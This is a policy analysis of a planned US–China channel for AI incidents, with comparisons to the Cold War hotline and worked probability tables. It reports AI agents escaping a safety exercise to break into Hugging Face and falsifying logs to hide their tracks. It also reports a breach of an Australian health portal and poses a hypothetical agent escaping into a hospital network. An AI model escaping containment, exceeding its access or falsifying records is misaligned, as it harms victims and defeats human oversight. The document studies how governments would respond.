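The design addresses AI mainly as a threat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* mentions AI-generated audio and video among the developments that could disrupt crisis communication. A leader who receives a faked video call would have good reason to want an authenticated text. The institute also suggests using the Puck in other emergencies, such as disasters, so leaders could use it to send a message about an AI incident.

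The European Leadership Network says CATALINK is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, and the prototype code is public. But in *The CATALINK Brief* (May 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology still lists technical development first among the project's tasks and asks for state supporters. The project's government funders are Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons.

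### Reports from companies to their governments

All the designs for talks between governments assume that the governments know what has happened. In 1963 they usually would have known, because they owned the missiles and bombers. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government may be among the last to hear about a failure.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities that police product safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as giving regulators early warning of dangerous patterns. The Commission issued a standard reporting template with the draft and invited comments until 7 November 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers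 a format that countries with different laws could share.

Companies also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* states that the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, so a warning to other companies doesn't necessarily reach a government.

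### An AI agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the American government broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks by itself. On a Friday night, the agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in China, where access to patient records becomes extremely slow. The American government does not know this has happened.

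| Step | Link between leaders | Agency channel | Rules for encounters | CATALINK | Company reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | No help | Helps if Beijing asks first | No help | No help | Encourages the company to watch its agent |
| Attribution | Little help | Technical staff can compare records | No help | No help | The company can identify its agent |
| Company report | No help | Depends on it | No help | No help | Its main purpose |
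| Government decision | Little help | Helps if there is an agreed trigger | No help | No help | Gives officials the facts |
| Message | Helps | Helps | Does not cover hospitals | Works, but so do ordinary networks | Stops at the border |
| Belief | A leader's word gets attention | Can supply evidence | No help | Proves who sent the message | Provides a record made at the time |

The company may notice first, unless the agent hides its tracks, as OpenAI's agents tried to do by falsifying logs in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. If the company doesn't notice first, the hospital's technicians will find the intruder. They will see stolen passwords and traffic from rented servers, the same traces that criminals and intelligence services leave.

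If Xi Jinping asked Trump about the intrusion at this point, Trump could only say that he would find out. The CIA's analysts had foreseen this problem in 1961. With a technical contact point, Chinese staff could send the times and server addresses to their American counterparts, who could check them with the few companies whose agents were capable of the intrusion.

The company then has to answer, but it might delay because it is unsure what happened or because an admission could bring lawsuits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even the European rule might not cover this case, because it applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent still in testing might not count as one.

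Once American officials know, they have to decide whether to tell Beijing, which depends on what triggers a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule Washington would have to send a warning as soon as it learned of the intrusion, perhaps before any patient came to harm. But it would also have to report many trivial cases, and staff in Beijing might stop reading the reports carefully. If the trigger were serious harm, as in Chan's example, the warning might come only after the hospital had shut down. A compromise could be to count unauthorised access only in listed sectors, such as healthcare, energy and finance, for which Jiang wanted special protection.

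Melanie Sisson, Jiang's American counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thought that communication should quickly reach the leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Agencies would probably handle a slowdown in a hospital network unless patients began to die.

Getting the message believed is harder, because a spy could also use "it was a runaway AI agent" as an excuse. The earlier calculation for the CIA's escaped missile shows how much belief depends on when the message is sent. Suppose Chinese officials who found an American intruder in the hospital would consider a deliberate operation and an accident equally likely. As before, r is the chance that a hostile government would send a message divided by the chance that an innocent one would. The figures are only illustrative.

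| Message from Washington | Chance if hostile | Chance if innocent | r | Probability of a deliberate operation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning before the hospital has noticed anything | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A bare explanation after the hospital has found the intruder | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| A later explanation with records and a way to shut the agent out | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

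An early warning about an intrusion is convincing because a spy who sent it would expose his own operation, unless he had already finished. Once the hospital has found the intruder, a spy would lose nothing by sending the same warning, so it barely changes the estimate of whether the intrusion was espionage. The message takes seconds to send in either case, and its value depends on how long the company waited before calling its government. A domestic reporting rule may therefore do more to make a warning believable than a better line to Beijing would, even though the rule itself involves no contact with Beijing.

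### False comfort and unwanted disclosures

The records that would convince Beijing might also show how the company's agents work and how closely the American government can monitor them. Beijing could also use questions to gather information, such as by reporting an intrusion that never happened to see how quickly Washington could check. Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on how governments use it, and that they can use it for coercive pressure and diplomatic games. Shoker and colleagues add that a third power might exploit communication between two others. The third power could, for example, attack the hospital from American servers and leave Washington to deny responsibility.

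CATALINK's encryption stops outsiders from reading a message but does not answer this objection, because the recipient can still learn something from it. A better reply is to limit what goes into the message. The hospital needs the server addresses, the times and a way to cut the agent off, which the company can provide without explaining how it trained the model. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries share incident reports through anonymised data, access controls and trusted third parties. Staying silent also protects the company less than it seems to, because the hospital's technicians already have the agent's traces on their own machines. Still, Triolo expected a channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

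The worry that a channel would give false comfort is harder to dismiss. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or adding an item to a summit statement. Officials might then point to the channel instead of paying for better monitoring. Some researchers reported a related Chinese objection after the balloon incident, that such measures make "increasingly brazen behavior" seem normal.

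Ruhl answers that crisis communication should be one layer of defence alongside prevention. That is sensible advice, but a government can ignore it. Regular exercises would be a more practical safeguard. Xiao suggested joint or parallel exercises in May 2026. If the American contact point took two days to identify a test agent in such an exercise, everyone involved would be concerned.

### How the designs compare with the hotline

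The table rates the five designs on the features that made the hotline easy to adopt. All entries except those in the last column are judgements.

| Design | Cost | Intrusion | Noticing a lapse | Limits on forces or AI | Balance of benefits | What existed by early September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link between leaders | Very low if they use existing lines | None | Easy for a dead line, but a refused call breaks no rule | None | Even | Articles and recommendations |
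| Agency channel | Low, plus trained staff | Each side admits failures | Hard, because silence may mean that nothing happened | None | Uncertain | An outline of agencies and tasks |
| Rules for encounters | Low | Little | Fairly easy, by watching the drones | Some limits on drones | Fairly even if both sides have drones | Think-tank studies and a 1972 model |
| CATALINK | Moderate | None | Fairly easy if operators test it | None | Even | Published designs and prototype code |
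| Company reporting | Falls mainly on companies | Regulators learn company secrets | Hard without inspections | None on forces, some burden on developers | Needs no foreign partner | European law, with draft guidance |

Of the proposed designs, a link between leaders is most like the 1963 hotline. It also adds the least, because Washington and Beijing already have lines between them and the problem has been unanswered calls.

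The agency channel looks nearly as modest, but a government could secretly neglect a duty to report incidents, just as it could neglect a duty to give advance notice of military movements. The governments could avoid this problem by making notification a right rather than a duty, as it was on the hotline, but they would then lose some of the early warnings that do most to make a message believable.

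The proposals also differ in how much work they leave to officials. A recommendation might say only that the two governments should tell each other about serious AI incidents. A text that officials could propose in negotiations might say that each government's contact point will inform the other within six hours of learning that an AI agent developed on its territory has entered, without permission, a computer system that supports medical care in the other country. Negotiators would argue over every phrase in that invented clause. Lawyers would ask when a government "learns" something, and what happens if a company in a third country has modified the agent.

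Nobody had published a clause of this kind for Washington and Beijing to negotiate over. Godek and Elmgren name the agencies but leave the definitions to the dialogue, which would at least meet Cai's objection to American definitions. The European rules have legal wording, but they govern what companies tell regulators. CATALINK has code and hardware designs, but no government has committed to using them.

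The hotline proposals of 1962 were vague too. But by that summer the hotline was in both governments' official proposals, and in August 2026 the AI designs apparently were not.

People who disagreed about much else were already supporting a channel because it carried little political risk. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* for direct talks between the governments, even if they were "quite modest at first". The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any agreement that would limit American AI companies, but it accepts crisis management channels because they would not constrain American development. Practitioners were more cautious about talks in general. When Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue, they gave only two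 a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software.

In July 2026 Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* judged that a crisis management mechanism Triolo had suggested was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Triolo had combined the mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and non-state actors. This package resembled the disarmament plans that had delayed the hotline clause in 1962, and a channel alone would require agreement on far less.

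## September–December 2026: The US–China channel for AI incidents

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Over the summer, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

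On Sunday 20 September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks on the proposal left out controls on chip exports, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Leaving out chips was sensible, because the communications clause made no progress in 1962 while Moscow tied it to disarmament, and tying this channel to chip exports would probably have delayed it just as long.

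Beijing accepted within five days. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit late on 25 September, Washington time. AFP's account of it, which ran in Bulgarian in 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай се обединяват срещу "свръхинтелекта"*, lists two results, a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel between the two governments to deal with AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

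Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The later announcement hardly contradicts them, because the channel seems to rest on matching public statements, and there is no sign of a signed text like the 1963 memorandum.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue, with the next round in November, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The American account is the same in substance. But Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence", while the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could matter when somebody has to define an incident. A channel for superintelligence might cover only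 the most advanced models, whereas a faulty delivery drone could count as an AI-related incident.

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position. The reporter said that China had favoured broad international rules for AI while the Americans wanted something limited to safety and early warning, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, didn't answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

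Guo also presented the AI dialogue as part of building "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump and Xi had adopted much the same phrase in May, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit records. This connection is slightly worrying because, if the two governments treat the channel as part of good relations, either may suspend it when relations turn bad, which is when it would be most useful.

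Trump played down the agreement. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relies on the Russian broadcaster RT, quotes him as saying that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, most of it on his new name for the technology. He did not want closer cooperation on developing AI because the United States was so far ahead.

### What came of the November talks

Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech on 10 November. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but more than six weeks after the summit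 it was still only planned.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its reading is consistent with the other reports.

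In the American account, the leaders agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Bessent told CNBC, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both leaders promised this, the promise matters more than the channel. But the Chinese reports contain only Xi's general wish for human control, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a person or a program had made a military decision.

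Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for him and adds that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September he had wanted regulation to stay exactly as it was, and in Shenzhen he had spoken against global rules. These positions are compatible if he will accept limits that the United States and China set for themselves. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the Americans seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping their technological advantage.

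As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed on a channel, but there is no public sign that they have opened it. There is also no known report of an AI dialogue session since September, though officials may have held one unannounced in Shenzhen, because the timetable called for talks that month. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expect to meet again, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

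Other agreements between the same leaders have also moved slowly. They created a Board of Trade after the May summit, and it first met on 13 November, by video conference, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board took about six months to meet even though both bureaucracies are used to working on tariffs.

### What the governments have left open

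After the September summit, neither government explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, as VietNamNet pointed out, and little has changed since.

American descriptions of what would trigger use of the channel have varied. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and five days later the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents in general. On 10 November Bessent spoke of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that each government would report incidents involving its own models. If that is accurate, the channel might not cover incidents involving a third country's AI system, one of the cases that earlier advocates of a hotline had in mind. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate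 AI threats* suggests a much wider scope, with warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, but gives no source.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A single rule could hardly cover both. After an accident, the developer's government has facts that the other lacks. If criminals attack a bank with an AI tool, both governments may know equally little and would need to investigate together.

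It is also unclear who would receive a warning. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, both deal mainly with economic policy. A finance ministry or trade delegation is not an obvious place for staff who can investigate a network intrusion at any hour. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

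No response times have become public either. A strict deadline for one government to notify the other would achieve little if a company could spend a week consulting its lawyers before telling its own government. Neither government has said whether the September agreement includes the rules on company reporting that Triolo thought had to come first.

Protecting sensitive information may be the hardest matter to settle because of chips, which Washington kept out of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times. If a Chinese company rented such chips in a third country in breach of those rules, and an agent it ran on them escaped, an honest report to Washington would include where the agent was running, which could be evidence of the breach. The company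 would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and Beijing might agree. The United States could promise not to use incident reports to enforce its export controls, but Chinese officials would probably doubt that promise.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules, but Xi still called for coordination on AI risks that week. For the moment, both governments seem able to talk about safety while arguing about chips. But the channel does not work yet, so suspending it would have been a weak protest.

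### Supporters and sceptics

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made perhaps the strongest case for the proposal. He told The Straits Times that the governments did not have to trust each other first, only to recognise that both were vulnerable. He hoped for named contact points, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents, so that officials could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, also called the September talks a success, but he expected substance only after the two sides had built mutual trust.

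If Chen is right, the US and China need a good deal of general conversation before they can agree on useful rules. The history of the hotline better supports Sun's view, since Washington and Moscow negotiated it eight months after nearly going to war. But the hotline agreement required very little trust, because neither government had to report its own failures.

JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, includes two more opinions. Qiu Zhenhai, who founded a research centre in Hong Kong, compared the talks to Cold War arms control and thought fiercer competition made such a channel more necessary. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, called the dialogue a good start but doubted it would settle the disputes over price competition, the pace of development or distillation (training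 a model on the output of a more advanced one).

Su is surely right, but an incident channel doesn't need to settle any of this. The 1963 hotline didn't settle the dispute over Berlin.

A more serious doubt is whether anyone would use the channel. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought both countries could easily set it up, but asked whether they would use it effectively. He also noted that the companies had no part in it. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The AI channel is meant for a very similar situation, in which one government has caused harm by accident and wants to explain itself to the other.

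Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspected that the September results were already near the limit of what the relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

Before the November meeting, the experts who spoke to VOA said it would be enough for the two sides to exchange information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this the "low-hanging fruit". It is doubtful that the Shenzhen meeting met even this low standard, because public accounts of it mention principles and plans but give no sign that either side described an incident to the other. Analysts warn in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile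 truce* (2026) that further talks depend on friendlier relations, which the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington could strain.

### The same questions about 1963 and 2026

Washington's hotline proposal can be traced to the American disarmament programme of 1961 because the programme and the title of the proposal paper both use the words "failure of communication". The sentences published in September 2026 are too short to trace in this way. They combine a dialogue with an incident channel, as Godek and Elmgren had proposed, and Ruhl had called for an "AI incidents hotline" in 2024, but everyone who works on the subject uses these words. The sentences don't include details that would identify a borrowed design, such as Xiao's list of events or the lead agencies named in the American plan.

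The names of the people involved might be better evidence than the wording of the proposals. Charles Stelle was on the American delegation in Geneva both before and after the missile crisis. The officials who drafted the September 2026 proposal are unknown, so nobody can yet check whether they took part in the earlier workshops and dialogues.

Prior discussion may still have helped. Scholars in both countries had publicly argued for contact points and crisis communication, so the American idea would not have been new to He Lifeng's staff. Beijing accepted in five days, whereas Moscow had taken 114. But the state visit gave the Chinese government a deadline and a reason to be agreeable. Chinese officials also had very little to study, while the American paper of December 1962 had at least explained when a leader might use the link.

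In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger, and slow messages hampered them both. The United States and China shared no such crisis in 2026. The incidents that summer involved an American company's agents, an AI platform and an Australian government portal. No Chinese victim is known, and there is no report that Washington and Beijing had trouble reaching each other about either incident. The incidents therefore showed that an event needing explanation could happen, but they didn't test how the two governments would explain one.

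Beijing was also worried about losing control of AI. In November, EconoTimes reported that two Chinese ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly for that reason. But fearing the same kind of accident unites two governments less than going through one together. A government that has never had to wait half a day for an urgent answer may not assign its best people to staff the channel overnight.

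The Hugging Face attack cannot have been the origin of the dialogue in the agreement, because the leaders were already discussing one at their May meeting, two months earlier. The incidents may have prompted the notification system, which Washington proposed publicly only after the summer. Bessent justified it by the need for the two countries to tell each other if something went wrong.

The biggest change since 1963 is in who controls the dangerous systems. Kennedy could ask a general where a bomber was, and the general could order it back, but Trump would have to ask a company, which might not know what its systems were doing, particularly if its agents had falsified their logs as OpenAI's did in July. An American official who passed on the company's first account could give Beijing false information in good faith, and correcting it a few days later would make Beijing less likely to believe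 the next message.

The two governments already have some suspicion to overcome. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to take output from American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If Beijing later reports that a Chinese company's AI agent has escaped and is inside an American electricity company's systems, American officials who assume that Chinese companies act with their government's knowledge will suspect a government operation from the start.

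The earlier hospital network example started from even odds that the intrusion was deliberate. To show the effect of this suspicion, the table repeats the calculation for officials who begin 80 per cent sure that it was, with the same illustrative values of r. A lower r means a more convincing message.

| Message | r | Starting at 50 per cent | Starting at 80 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning before the victim notices | 0.04 | 4 per cent | 14 per cent |
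| Later explanation with records | 0.125 | 11 per cent | 33 per cent |

If officials start out thinking the intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as not, a late explanation with good records reassures them almost as well as an early warning. Officials who start out more suspicious would still see a one-in-three chance that it was deliberate after a late explanation, which might be enough for some of them to recommend retaliation. So the less the two governments trust each other, the more they gain from an early warning.

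### A link or a notification agreement?

Newspapers called the new channel a hotline, but Bessent's descriptions sound more like the later agreements between Washington and Moscow. The table compares the new channel with the original 1963 line, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987.

| Feature | Hotline, 1963 | Agreements of 1971 and 1987 | AI channel, early December 2026 |
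| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Any urgent message | Notice of particular events | Alerts about serious AI incidents |
| Users | Heads of government | The leaders' line, then staffed centres as well | Not announced |
| Trigger | An undefined emergency | Named events | An undefined incident |
| Equipment | Teletypes, cable, radio and ciphers | The existing hotline, then two permanent centres | Not announced |
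| Practice | Hourly tests | Routine notifications once the centres were running | None reported |

The AI channel clearly resembles the later agreements in purpose, because it would carry reports of a certain kind of event. Its public description is as loose as the hotline's, and it has had less practical preparation than either the hotline or the later agreements. The closest match may be the American treaty outline of April 1962, which called for "rapid and reliable communications" and left everything else for later.

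Washington and Moscow also took these steps in a different order. They had a working line for eight years before they agreed to use it to report nuclear accidents, and agreed to set up the centres 16 years after that. Washington and Beijing are trying to begin with incident reports. They could save time by using an existing line, such as the one for cyber incidents, but have not said whether they will.

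The AI channel has no defined triggers. Critics reasonably object to this, but the hotline had none either until 1971. In 1967 Kosygin and Johnson decided for themselves that a war in the Middle East was urgent enough to justify using it. A list of triggers might even have discouraged their best use of the line, when Johnson explained why American aircraft were flying towards the damaged *Liberty*. A list of nuclear accidents would not have covered that message, because no nuclear weapon was involved.

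That freedom suited heads of government. A duty officer in an agency can't decide alone to tell a rival power about an American company's failure, and the company's lawyers will want to know exactly what it has to report. If Trump and Xi intend to use the channel themselves, they could manage without defined triggers for years, but the lack of them would soon be a serious fault in a channel between agencies. The governments therefore need to decide who will use the channel before anyone can judge how much the lack of triggers matters.

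The June 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency, but it did settle who would run each terminal and deliver the messages. Compared with it, the new channel's lack of publicly known offices looks like a more serious gap than its lack of defined triggers. An American official who learned of an escaped AI agent today would have no publicly known office in Beijing to warn through the channel.

It is early to fault the two governments for this, though. Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum 76 days after Moscow accepted the idea, which for the AI channel would be 10 December 2026. The hotline opened 261 days after the Americans proposed it, and at that pace the AI channel would open in early June 2027.
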